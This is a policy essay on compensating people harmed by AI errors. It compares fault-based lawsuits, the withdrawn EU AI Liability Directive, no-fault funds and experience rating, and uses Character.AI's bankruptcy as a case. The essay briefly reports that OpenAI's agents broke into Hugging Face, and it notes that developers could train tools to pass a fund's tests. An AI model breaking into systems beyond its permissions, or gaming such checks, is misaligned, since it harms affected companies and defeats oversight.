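In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit if they had already refused a request for it. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

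The proposal also dealt with the link between a careless act and what the AI system then did. Suppose the hospital ran the tool on images from an old scanner, against the developer's instructions. The patient could prove this breach but might never be able to prove that it caused the blank result. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed the link if it was reasonably likely. The patient would still have had to prove that the blank result delayed the diagnosis and that the delay did harm.

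This would have helped people the product rules leave out. It covered careless users of AI, such as employers and banks, as well as developers, and it applied to any loss that national fault law already compensated. But it eased proof without creating new rights, so people in a country whose law gave no claim for lost money would still have had no claim.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Interest revived after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act is already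 a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

Kokalari's argument is stronger for physical injuries than for other losses. The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages, but a breach of its safety requirements can lead a court to presume a defect under the product rules. That presumption does not help a wrongly rejected job applicant. Supporters of new rules also want AI companies to be liable like the makers of other products. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not achieve this, because it only made fault easier to prove.

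### What claimants must prove to a fund

Claimants to a no-fault fund don't have to prove breach, but they still have to establish causation. The American vaccine programme makes this easier for some claimants with a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must begin. The table includes, for example, a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, if it begins 3 to 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine. If an injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves that something else did.

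People whose injuries are not listed in the Vaccine Injury Table must prove causation themselves. Under *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), a claimant needs a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between vaccination and injury. The claimant must still show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, but the appeal court refused to require published studies supporting the theory and said that close cases should go to the claimant. This is easier than proving causation in most product liability cases, though it still takes medical experts and often a hearing.

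A fund for AI harm could use a table too. One entry might cover a tumour diagnosed within two years of a scan that the tool had passed, if the tumour is visible on that scan. Patients would no longer need the tool's logs, but the fund would pay for many misses that the tool had not caused. In the example where misses rise from 4 to 6, it would pay all six patients, although the tool harmed only two. Keeping the table accurate would also be harder than it is for vaccines. Scientists can study the same vaccine in millions of people over many years, while an update to a scan tool could make its entry out of date within weeks.

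In Sweden and Denmark, the patient must show that the care, the diagnosis or the equipment more likely than not caused the injury. This is separate from whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the harm, and a patient who proves only the second point will lose the claim. For example, if a specialist would have found the tumour, but it was already incurable and earlier treatment would have changed nothing, the missed diagnosis caused no injury for the insurer to compensate.

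New Zealand's 2005 reform shows how far a compensation fund can reduce what injured people must prove. Under the old test of medical misadventure, patients had to prove either a careless error or a "medical mishap", a rare and severe result of proper treatment. Claims rose sharply after Parliament abolished the test. The end of the fault test can't explain the whole rise, because the reform also covered common and minor injuries that would not have counted as mishaps. Patients must still prove that treatment caused their injury. In *ACC v Ambros* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that an increased risk of injury is not enough, although judges may infer a cause from the circumstances when medical science cannot settle the matter.

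New Zealand's patients do avoid one part of the causation problem. ACC treats human and AI errors alike, so nobody has to work out which of the six misses the tool caused. Each patient only has to show that someone should have found the tumour and that the delay did harm.

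## Who gets paid, how much, how soon and at what cost?

Many people harmed by an AI error probably never bring a claim, because they do not find out that there was an error. The patient with the missed tumour learns of the error only because the doctors look at the first scan again. A hospital in another city might have found and treated the tumour without asking for the old images. A job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects knows even less. The employer sends the same refusal to everyone it turns down, so the applicant cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

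### How many injured people get as far as a payment?

Injured people drop out at every stage of the legal process, and these losses compound. Suppose a scan tool harms 100 patients by missing their tumours. Fifty learn of the error, and 25 of those ask a lawyer for help. Lawyers accept 10 of the cases and win or settle 6, but one defendant has no money. Five patients are paid. The tool's developer and the hospitals have then paid for only 5 of the 100 injuries, which weakens their reason to prevent more. The figures are invented, but they show why the size of awards can be a misleading measure of a legal system, since larger awards would help only the five patients who are paid.

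A no-fault fund helps more people get through the later stages, because they don't have to find a lawyer or a solvent defendant. If all 50 patients who knew about the error applied to a fund and it accepted 80% of their claims, 40 would receive something instead of five. The other 50 would still get nothing if the fund waited for applications, because they don't know they were harmed. Denmark requires health staff to tell patients about such injuries, but this helps only if the staff notice them.

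AI could make people harmed by errors easier to find, because a faulty version of a scan tool tends to make the same mistake wherever hospitals use it, while a careless radiologist's mistakes are scattered. If the hospitals have kept the images, they can run a corrected version of the tool on them, have radiologists check anything it newly marks, and write to the patients affected. A fund could require this search after a serious fault and invite those patients to claim. Under fault-based litigation, the hospital and the developer have less reason to search, because they would be paying to find people who might sue them.

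### When will a lawyer take the case?

An American lawyer on a contingency fee puts time into the case and usually pays the experts in advance, so a sound claim may still be too small to be worth taking. Suppose a patient has lost $300,000 and has an even chance of winning, and the experts and documents will cost $80,000, which the lawyer gets back only after a win. With a fee of one third, the lawyer earns $100,000 if the patient wins and loses $80,000 if not. The average gain is $10,000 for what may be several years of work. If the patient had lost $900,000, the average gain would be $110,000.

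Much of the difference in what claims are worth comes from lost earnings. If an error in diagnosing a tumour leaves a 40-year-old surgeon unable to operate, the claim may be worth millions. A pensioner harmed by the same error has lost no wages and, in a state that caps compensation for pain and suffering, may not find a lawyer.

Legal costs can also let the developer avoid paying. A claim against it requires a machine learning expert and a fight over documents, which might add another $100,000. If the hospital's insurer offers a reasonable settlement, the patient's lawyer has little reason to pursue the developer. The patient loses nothing by stopping there, but the developer then pays only if the hospital pursues it.

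Compensation funds can make it easier to pursue a modest claim with an uncertain outcome. New Zealand's fund mostly makes lawyers unnecessary for an initial claim. The US vaccine programme pays lawyers even when a reasonable claim fails, so they can afford to take such cases, but this raises administrative costs.

### Terms of service and small losses

People who use an AI service directly have usually accepted its terms, which may limit what they can recover. A liability cap is often the amount the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a customer who pays $20 a month for an AI agent could recover at most $240, even if the agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account.

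Many American companies also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and forbid customers to join a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The US Supreme Court upheld such a ban in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which began when a couple was charged about $30 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Fowler lost almost the same amount when his agent bought the eggs. If an agent wasted $30 for each of a million users, they would lose $30 million in total, but hardly any of them would spend a day on arbitration to get $30 back.

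Lawyers have found a partial answer in mass arbitration, where they file thousands of individual claims at once. The company often has to pay a fee for each claim, and the total can exceed the amounts in dispute and push it to settle. This works best when every customer has suffered the same simple loss, and less well for AI agents, whose mistakes depend on what each user asked for.

These clauses matter much less for bodily injuries. The patient with the missed tumour never accepted the developer's terms. British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from contracting out of liability to the injured person. But if the hospital pays the patient $300,000 and its contract limits the developer's liability to $50,000, the hospital must cover the remaining $250,000.

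Legislation could also take claims away from people who never accepted any terms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting leading AI companies opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies. In return, they would be protected from injury claims over their customers' misuse of the models. A person defrauded with a chatbot's help would have to seek compensation from the fraudster, who may be anonymous or penniless. Ball would require certified companies to meet a heightened standard of care, which might reduce the number of victims, but the remaining victims would be unable to claim against the defendant most able to pay.

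### What American workers gained when they stopped suing

A rare direct comparison of payments under the two systems comes from American workplaces a century ago. Fishback and Kantor find that workers' compensation, though it replaced only part of lost income, was on average 1.7 to 4 times as generous as negligence law, because it paid far more people and most negligence payments had been small.

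The figures for fatal accidents are the most reliable, since a death is hard to conceal and equally severe under either system. Under negligence law, families that received anything got about one year of the dead worker's earnings on average. The average over all families was about half a year's earnings, which implies that roughly half got nothing. A 1915 survey, taken after no-fault compensation replaced negligence law, found that only 2.9% of such families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut got nothing. Most of these cases probably fell outside the scheme, for example because the accident had not happened at work or the worker had been drunk.

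Payments rose too. In New Jersey, the family of a man on the average wage of $14.83 a week could expect $6.67 a week for nearly six years. Fishback and Kantor put the present value of those payments at $1,840, the amount a family would have had to invest at 5% interest to produce the same income. That was about two and a half years' pay, near the low end of the range for most states, which ran from 1.94 to 8.26 years.

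Nonfatal injuries are harder to compare. Fishback and Kantor used interviews with New York workers hurt in 1907 to calculate what the state's 1914 compensation law would have paid for similar accidents. The new law would have replaced at least 1.75 times as much in lost wages as the old system did. The true ratio was probably higher, because many minor accidents went unreported under the old system and their victims presumably received little or nothing.

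A fund for AI errors might not produce such a large improvement. The special defences that defeated many workers' claims in 1910 would rarely defeat a patient's claim today, so abolishing the fault requirement removed a bigger obstacle then than it would now. The families of dead workers also knew that an accident had happened and who the employer was, whereas a fund for AI errors would have to reach people who know neither that an error occurred nor which company made the software.

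What families received depended on administration as well as the rules. In Ohio, the average payment to a bereaved family was 98.8% of what the statute promised, and in Connecticut it was 99.9%. Both states had set up public bodies to make sure families received their money. Fishback and Kantor suspect that families did less well in states that left disputes to the courts.

### Delay and overhead

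Lawsuits over AI can take years to pay out. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and an appeal could still change the result. Some claimants, such as a patient whose cancer has spread, may not live that long.

Delay also lowers the amount a claimant will accept to settle. Suppose the patient has an even chance of winning $300,000 in five years. After the lawyer takes a third, the patient would receive $100,000 on average, which is worth about $78,000 today at 5% interest. An immediate offer of $120,000 would leave $80,000 after the fee. Accepting it is sensible, although it covers little more than a quarter of the loss. A patient who has stopped working and has rent to pay may accept even less.

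Legal costs can take most of the money in a hard case that goes to trial. If the patient wins $300,000, the lawyer takes $100,000 and recovers the $80,000 spent on experts and documents, which leaves the patient $120,000. If the hospital and the developer have each spent $75,000 on their defence, they have paid $450,000 in total, of which the patient receives 27%. Much less would go to legal costs in an early settlement. Any estimate of overhead should include the claimant's legal costs as well as the defendants', because insurers record the claimant's lawyer's fee as part of the compensation.

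A fund avoids most of these costs by not investigating fault, but it can also reduce its administrative costs by refusing difficult claims after a brief review. Low costs are a good sign only if a large share of injured people receive adequate payments.

### How compensation funds fail claimants

Some failures come from fixed amounts written into a statute. The 1986 Act that set the US vaccine programme's $250,000 limit for pain and suffering did not link it to inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, a fixed sum loses about 70% of its purchasing power in 40 years. Sweden's maximum does rise with inflation.

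The vaccine statute has long limited the number of special masters who hear claims to eight, so a surge in claims makes everyone wait longer. Claimants who have waited long enough may leave the program and sue, but the limits on suing manufacturers often make that a poor choice. Surges are a particular danger for an AI fund, because one bad update could injure people in hundreds of hospitals within a month.

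The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program is a harsher American fund. It covers injuries from vaccines, drugs and devices used in a declared public health emergency, including the Covid-19 vaccines. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they face several other obstacles:

- They must apply within a year of receiving the product, whereas the ordinary vaccine programme generally allows three years from the first symptom.
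- They need compelling medical and scientific evidence that the product caused the injury, which may not exist yet for a new product.
- The programme pays medical costs and lost income that nobody else covers, but nothing for pain and suffering or for lawyers.
- Officials of the health department decide the claims, and claimants can ask the department to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court.

The same law protects manufacturers from nearly all lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct, so claimants who are refused compensation usually get nothing. This protection helped Congress get companies to supply products quickly in an emergency.

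These rules would work badly for AI errors. The missed tumour was found twelve months after the first scan, so a one-year limit would have left the patient almost no time to apply. Scientific evidence about a particular version of the tool might appear only after the developer had replaced that version. An AI fund that barred lawsuits on these terms could easily leave injured people worse off than negligence law does, even though the fund required no proof of fault.

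### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A claimant who wins can collect only what the defendant or its insurer can pay. Lawyers call a defendant without enough assets or insurance "judgment-proof", and a well-known AI company can come close to that position quickly. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. On 12 October 2026, its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which in American law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business.

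Character.ai agreed to settle five lawsuits by families, including Megan Garcia's, earlier in the same year that it filed for bankruptcy, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

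Computing was the company's largest expense, at $56.1 million between January and August 2026, compared with $19.7 million for staff, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month. The case is therefore weak evidence that liability ruins AI companies, but better evidence that an AI company with millions of users can have little money for the people it harms.

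If the company goes bankrupt, lawsuits against it stop automatically, and claimants have to file their claims in the bankruptcy by a deadline. Lenders with a right to particular assets and the lawyers and advisers who run the bankruptcy are paid before them. People with injury claims normally share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. That includes a family still waiting for a settlement to be paid, though a family the company had already paid would probably keep the money.

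The company is also selling its assets. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that the company published, says it wants to sell them "free and clear" of all claims, so the buyer would not take over its old debts. Claimants would seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition first agreed to pay $10 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order stating that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale closes.

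An auction then raised the price. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

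The cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney's payment is all cash, the two sales will raise $44.7 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, which may not include the full value of undecided lawsuits. If secured lenders and bankruptcy costs took $15 million and ordinary creditors had valid claims for $60 million, those creditors would share the remaining $29.7 million, just under 50 cents per dollar owed. A family with a $1 million claim would receive about $495,000. The company may have other assets or insurance, which would improve that result.

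Protecting the buyer from past liabilities may raise the sale price, though it looks unfair to the families. If the business is worth $32 million without those liabilities and a buyer expected them to cost $40 million, nobody would buy it, and creditors would get only what the assets sold for separately. The arrangement is much harder on people who do not yet know they have a claim. Parents who discover their child's conversations with a chatbot next year may find that the deadline has passed, the old company has paid out its money and the new owner is not liable. American courts have approved trusts for future victims of bankrupt asbestos companies, but a sale does not automatically create one.

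State governments have intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy, mainly over safety and privacy rather than compensation. Massachusetts and other states asked for any sale to include safeguards for children and consumers (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia later opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company now promises not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer.

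That promise protects children's privacy, but those conversations may be a family's best evidence. If the old company deletes them before it closes, the family will find it harder to prove a claim against anyone else involved. The court could protect both the privacy and the evidence by ordering someone independent to keep the records and release them only to the users, their families or a court.

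Some claimants can sue another defendant if the developer goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally stops lawsuits only against the bankrupt company, so Google, a co-defendant in Garcia's case, would not automatically be protected from new lawsuits. The patient with the missed tumour is better placed still, because the hospital is likely to have insurance even if the developer is a start-up with six months' cash. Someone harmed by a chatbot at home may have only the developer to sue.

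Legislators could require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as Sweden requires of health care providers, but policies have limits and insurers may exclude the risks they understand least. If an AI company went bankrupt, a fund that had collected levies in advance could pay the victims at once and then file its own claim in the bankruptcy. Other companies' levies would cover whatever the fund failed to recover.

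## Which system makes developers reduce errors?

Under either system, a developer's incentive to prevent errors depends on how much of the harm is compensated and how much of that compensation the developer pays. A no-fault fund can compensate victims, but if careful companies' levies cover the harm a careless company causes, the careless company has little reason to change. A lawsuit can make the responsible company pay, but few injuries end in a payment.

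### When does testing pay for itself?

Economists usually assume that a company spends more on safety as long as the next dollar spent saves it more than a dollar. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it. Suppose that a share *k* of the harm leads to compensation, and that the company pays a share *s* of that compensation. A precaution that prevents harm worth *H* then saves the company *k* × *s* × *H*, and the company takes it if it costs less than that.

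Suppose the scan tool makes 20 serious errors a year, each of which does $200,000 of harm. Spending another $1 million a year on testing would cut the errors to 10 and prevent $2 million of harm. Society would come out $1 million ahead each year, but the developer compares the $1 million it spends only with its own savings.

Under strict liability, the developer bears the full cost of every successful claim, so *s* is 1. If a tenth of the harm leads to compensation (*k* = 0.1), testing saves the developer 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, which is too little to make it test.

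Negligence gives a developer a stronger incentive to test, because testing ends its liability altogether. If courts consider it careless to skip the tests, a developer that skips them pays for a tenth of the $4 million of harm, or $400,000. A developer that tests pays nothing, even for the 10 errors that remain. This saving is twice as large as under strict liability, but still too small.

Now suppose a no-fault fund compensates 80% of the harm, and ten developers of equal size split the bill equally. Each pays a tenth of the compensation for its own errors, so testing saves the developer 0.8 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $160,000. The fund compensates eight times as much harm as the lawsuits do but gives the developer less reason to prevent it. Experience rating, which sets each company's levy by its own record of harm, changes this result. A developer that pays all the compensation for its own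 errors will test, because testing saves it $1.6 million.

| | Share of harm compensated (*k*) | Developer's share of the bill (*s*) | Saved by testing | Does it spend $1 million on tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | 0.1 | 1 | $200,000 | No |
| **Negligence** | 0.1 | 1 | $400,000 | No |
| **Fund with a flat levy** | 0.8 | 0.1 | $160,000 | No |
| **Fund with full experience rating** | 0.8 | 1 | $1.6 million | Yes |

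Lawsuits would also make testing worthwhile if more injured people received compensation. Under strict liability, *k* × $2 million must exceed the $1 million cost of testing, so *k* must be above 0.5. Under negligence, *k* × $4 million must exceed $1 million, so *k* must be above 0.25. The fund could make testing worthwhile without full experience rating. If it charged the responsible developer 60% of each payment and split the rest equally among all ten developers, the responsible developer would pay 64% in total. Testing would then save that developer $1.02 million, slightly more than it costs.

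Negligence works at the lowest rate of compensation, but only if the court knows that the developer should have done these particular tests. If the court is satisfied with the industry's standard tests, as Weil expects, and these do not include the extra $1 million of testing, the developer is not liable even if it skips the extra testing, so doing it saves no money. Negligence also gives the developer no reason to do more than the court requires. Suppose spending a further $300,000 would cut the errors from 10 to 5 and prevent another $1 million of harm. A developer that had already met the court's standard would not spend it under negligence, but would under strict liability if *k* were above 0.3.

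A developer that is sued may also pay only part of the compensation. If the hospital pays half of every claim, the developer's *s* falls to 0.5, and strict liability would make the testing worthwhile only if every injury led to full compensation. Similarly, if an insurer charges every developer the same premium whatever its record, lawsuits give the developer about as little incentive to reduce errors as a flat levy does.

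### No-fault insurance and road deaths

The model depends on the assumption that people respond to the prospect of paying. Researchers have mostly tested this by studying places that changed their laws, and the most direct test of a switch from lawsuits to no-fault compensation comes from car insurance. By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only if their injuries or costs pass a threshold. If liability makes drivers more careful, road deaths should have risen in those states after the switch.

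*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so earlier researchers could not tell which change had affected drivers. Cohen and Dehejia therefore compared no-fault states with states where insurance was compulsory but drivers remained fully liable. They controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income and crime.

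Cohen and Dehejia estimate that limiting drivers' liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year nationwide. Deaths were also higher where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if liability makes drivers more careful. But when they looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The shorter period reduces the risk that unrelated trends distort the result, but it also provides far less data.

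Other researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance has any effect on accidents. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) also linked no-fault laws to higher death rates, using data from 1968 to 1994. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), which brings together earlier reviews, counts six studies that found 2% to 15% more fatal accidents and five that found no effect. One of those five, by Heaton and Helland (2008), covered the widest range of accidents. The true effect is probably somewhere between nothing and a modest increase.

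Software developers might respond more strongly to liability than drivers do. Drivers have a reason to be careful whatever the law says, because they could die in a crash. A developer's staff aren't hurt when the scan tool misses a tumour, and the company decides in advance how much to spend on testing. The no-fault states also kept lawsuits for the more serious injuries, so the studies measure the effect of removing only some liability.

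### Why workers' compensation made workplaces safer

Workers' compensation also replaced lawsuits with no-fault payments, but the evidence suggests that it reduced deaths. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated from the relationship between benefits and deaths that fatality rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Every state had a scheme by then, so they extrapolated this figure rather than comparing states with and without one.

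The likely explanation is experience rating. *Workers' Compensation, Wages, and the Risk of Injury* (Ehrenberg, 1985) describes how small employers pay a premium based on the record of their whole industry. The larger the employer, the more its own record counts, and the premiums of very large employers depend only on their own records. In the model, *s* rises with company size until it reaches 1.

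Ehrenberg also shows how a badly financed fund could make workplaces more dangerous than no fund at all. If workers know the risks and can easily change jobs, a dangerous employer has to pay higher wages to attract them, which gives it a reason to prevent accidents. Once a fund covers injuries, workers will accept less extra pay for danger. If the levy does not reflect the employer's own injuries, the employer saves on wages without paying more to the fund, and spends less on safety. Under full experience rating, where the levy fully reflects the employer's own injuries, the higher levy cancels the saving on wages. If wages never reflected the full danger, full experience rating makes the workplace safer.

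Most people harmed by AI errors are not paid extra for bearing the risk. Patients get no extra money for having their scans read by an unreliable tool, and job applicants get none for being screened by faulty software. An experience-rated levy would therefore give developers a safety incentive without displacing an existing one of this kind.

*Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* tested experience rating indirectly, using data from 25 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1979. Higher benefits can raise injury rates, because workers may take less care or report injuries they would otherwise have ignored. But higher benefits also give employers more reason to prevent accidents if their premiums depend on their own injury records. If experience rating works, higher benefits should raise injury rates less in large companies, where this link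 is stronger, than in small ones. The paper found this pattern for injuries overall, but the evidence was weaker for injuries that led to lost workdays. Other differences between large and small companies, such as having safety staff, could also explain the pattern.

Under experience rating, an employer can improve its record without preventing any accidents. Ehrenberg points out that employers have a reason to challenge claims and to hurry injured workers back to their jobs. Deaths are much harder to dispute, so the estimate by Viscusi and Moore is more convincing than a fall in minor claims would be. A developer whose payments depended on its record would likewise have a reason to contest every claim over a missed tumour. The fund could protect patients by paying them first and arguing with the developer afterwards, but the disputes would still cost money.

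New Zealand's fund does not create this incentive. Neither the scan tool's developer nor the hospital pays a levy for the treatment injuries it causes, so *s* is zero for both.

### Doctors and damage caps

State caps on compensation for pain and suffering lower what a careless doctor or hospital can expect to pay. If liability prevents errors, patients should suffer more of them after a state introduces a cap.

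Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. An earlier version, which the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell in 2015, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. In the five states, a broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15%. Deaths did not noticeably increase, and the injuries rose only gradually, which may be why studies of deaths, or of the first years after a reform, had missed the change. The data came from hospital billing records, which leave out some injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that something else in those five states could have caused the increase.

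Most studies have found no such harm. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering damages have not generally made patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported the research, and hospitals benefit from caps. But van Rooij and Brownlee, who had no such funding, report similar findings from earlier reviews. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that some of these null results may mean the data were too imprecise to reveal an effect.

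Malpractice law puts very little pressure on individual doctors, so these results do not show that developers would ignore liability. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, according to Engstrom, and an insurer rarely raises a doctor's premium after a claim. Both *k* and *s* are therefore close to zero, and capping an already tiny expected payment should not change much.

Raising the standard of care seems to have mattered more than caps on damages. Frakes and Jena (2016) found that when states held doctors to a higher standard, there were fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications in areas where care had been poor. They detected no change where care was already good. If the same is true of AI, clearly stating which tests developers must run could reduce errors more than larger damages awards would.

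The other change is that many states have limited joint and several liability, so that each defendant pays mainly for its own share of the fault. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which care during pregnancy and birth improved after such a reform, three with no detectable effect and none in which care got worse. This may be because careless doctors could no longer leave hospitals to pay their share, which raised the doctors' *s*. Proposals to make AI deployers and users jointly liable would help victims collect their money, but could weaken the incentive to be careful for whichever party expects the other to pay.

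### Too much caution

Liability can also lead to precautions that are not worth their cost. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment on a military base, so Frakes and Gruber could study care that carried no risk of a malpractice suit. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for these patients and that hospital spending was lower. For births, doctors' immunity from suits had no detectable effect on patients' health. Some tests given to patients who can sue may therefore protect the doctor more than the patient.

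The scan tool's developer could protect itself in the same way. Missed tumours lead to claims, while false alarms rarely do, so the cheapest way to reduce its liability may be to make the tool mark far more suspicious areas. More patients would then have needless biopsies, and radiologists might begin to ignore the marks. An experience-rated fund would create the same problem if it paid only for missed tumours.

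A related problem is that liability makes a developer pay for the harm its product causes but doesn't reward it for the harm the product prevents. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 4 of every 100 tumours. With a new tool they miss 2, but one of those is a tumour they would have found without it. The tool has prevented three misses and caused one, and the developer may have to pay for the one it caused. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that a bias against new kinds of risk would discourage new products, even ones safer than those they replace.

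Weil replies that customers will pay a higher price for an AI product whose benefits exceed its risks, so the developer can cover its liability and still make a profit. This works if the customer gets the benefits. A hospital that uses AI to find two more tumours in every hundred may save patients' lives without earning more money, so it may refuse to pay the higher price.

### Do companies respond differently from doctors?

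Van Rooij and Brownlee examine seven areas of law, and the liability of company directors to shareholders is the only one where the studies consistently suggest that liability deters. Companies that bought their directors insurance against shareholder lawsuits were more likely to overpay for other companies and to have to correct their published earnings. A developer's decision to release a product early is more like decisions of this kind than like a doctor's decisions about a patient.

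The same research gives reason to doubt that insurers will supervise AI companies. Insurers charged companies more if shareholders seemed likely to sue, but it is unclear whether the higher premiums made directors more cautious. Researchers who interviewed people in the industry found that insurers did not monitor how the companies behaved. There is much less evidence on product liability, the area of law closest to AI. The 1992 review that van Rooij and Brownlee rely on included only two studies of it, with mixed results.

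People may respond differently to a 10% chance of paying $200,000 and a certainty of paying $20,000, although the two have the same effect in the model. Research on crime suggests that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, and that punishment starts to deter only when its likelihood reaches somewhere between 25% and 40%. In a laboratory game that van Rooij and Brownlee describe, students could claim damages from players who harmed them. Cooperation broke down unless the chance of being able to claim was high enough or the damages were three times the usual amount.

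If companies behave like the students, a fund that compensates most victims and charges the developer responsible would deter more errors than rare lawsuits with large awards, even if developers paid the same total. A large developer with lawyers and actuaries may weigh the risk of a lawsuit more rationally than a student in a game. But its engineers and product managers make many of the decisions that cause errors, and they may never think about an unlikely lawsuit.

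### What is different about software?

Unlike a careless radiologist, who harms one hospital's patients, a faulty tool makes the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. This increases the harm, but it also makes prevention a better investment. Suppose ten times as many hospitals use the scan tool, so that it makes 200 serious errors a year, and $1 million of testing would still halve them. The testing would now prevent $20 million of harm. Even if only a tenth of the harm leads to compensation, testing would save the developer $2 million under strict liability and $1.6 million under the flat levy. Both savings exceed the cost of testing, so either system would give the developer a reason to test.

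Weak incentives may be enough for the most widely used products, because each dollar of testing protects many people. They are a bigger problem for specialised tools, such as one that a few dozen hospitals use to look for a rare childhood cancer. Testing such a tool costs about as much, but it prevents fewer errors and the developer has less income to pay for it.

Developers can also correct every copy of a product that runs on their servers with a single update, whereas a hospital has to retrain its radiologists one by one. Suppose a faulty update causes two serious errors a week, and an emergency fix would cost $100,000 more than waiting ten weeks for the next planned release. Waiting would cause $4 million of harm. Strict liability with *k* at 0.1 would cost the developer $400,000 of that, and the flat levy $320,000, so the developer would issue the fix immediately under either system.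 Almost any liability is enough to make a developer fix a known error when the fix is cheap. The design of the compensation system matters most for expensive precautions, such as long trials before release, and for looking for errors that nobody has reported.

Experience rating works well for frequent errors and badly for rare ones. With *k* at 0.8, the untested scan tool would generate about 16 claims a year and the tested one about 8. Chance would move these numbers by three or four in a typical year, so the fund could tell the two apart fairly quickly. This is much harder if a careless developer causes an error only once every ten years on average, and a careful developer once every twenty. If the errors occur at random, 37% of the careless developers would still have a clean record after a decade, compared with 61% of the careful ones, so the fund could learn very little from a developer's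 record about how careful it is.

Full experience rating would still charge both developers the right amount on average, but the careless one might pay nothing for nine years and then receive a bill that would bankrupt it. Charging it the average rate for its industry, as insurers do with small employers, makes the bill predictable but gives the developer less reason to be careful. A new product has no record, and a major update can make an old record misleading. Claims also arrive late, when the developer may already have replaced the tool or sold the business.

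A fund could avoid some of these problems by basing the levy on tests instead of past claims. It can easily run every company's tool on the same scans every year, which it could not do with a thousand radiologists. A developer whose tool missed more tumours would pay more from its first day on the market. The fund would have to keep the scans secret and change them regularly, because developers would otherwise train their tools to pass the test. Testing a general-purpose agent would be much harder, because it can fail in ways that no test anticipates.

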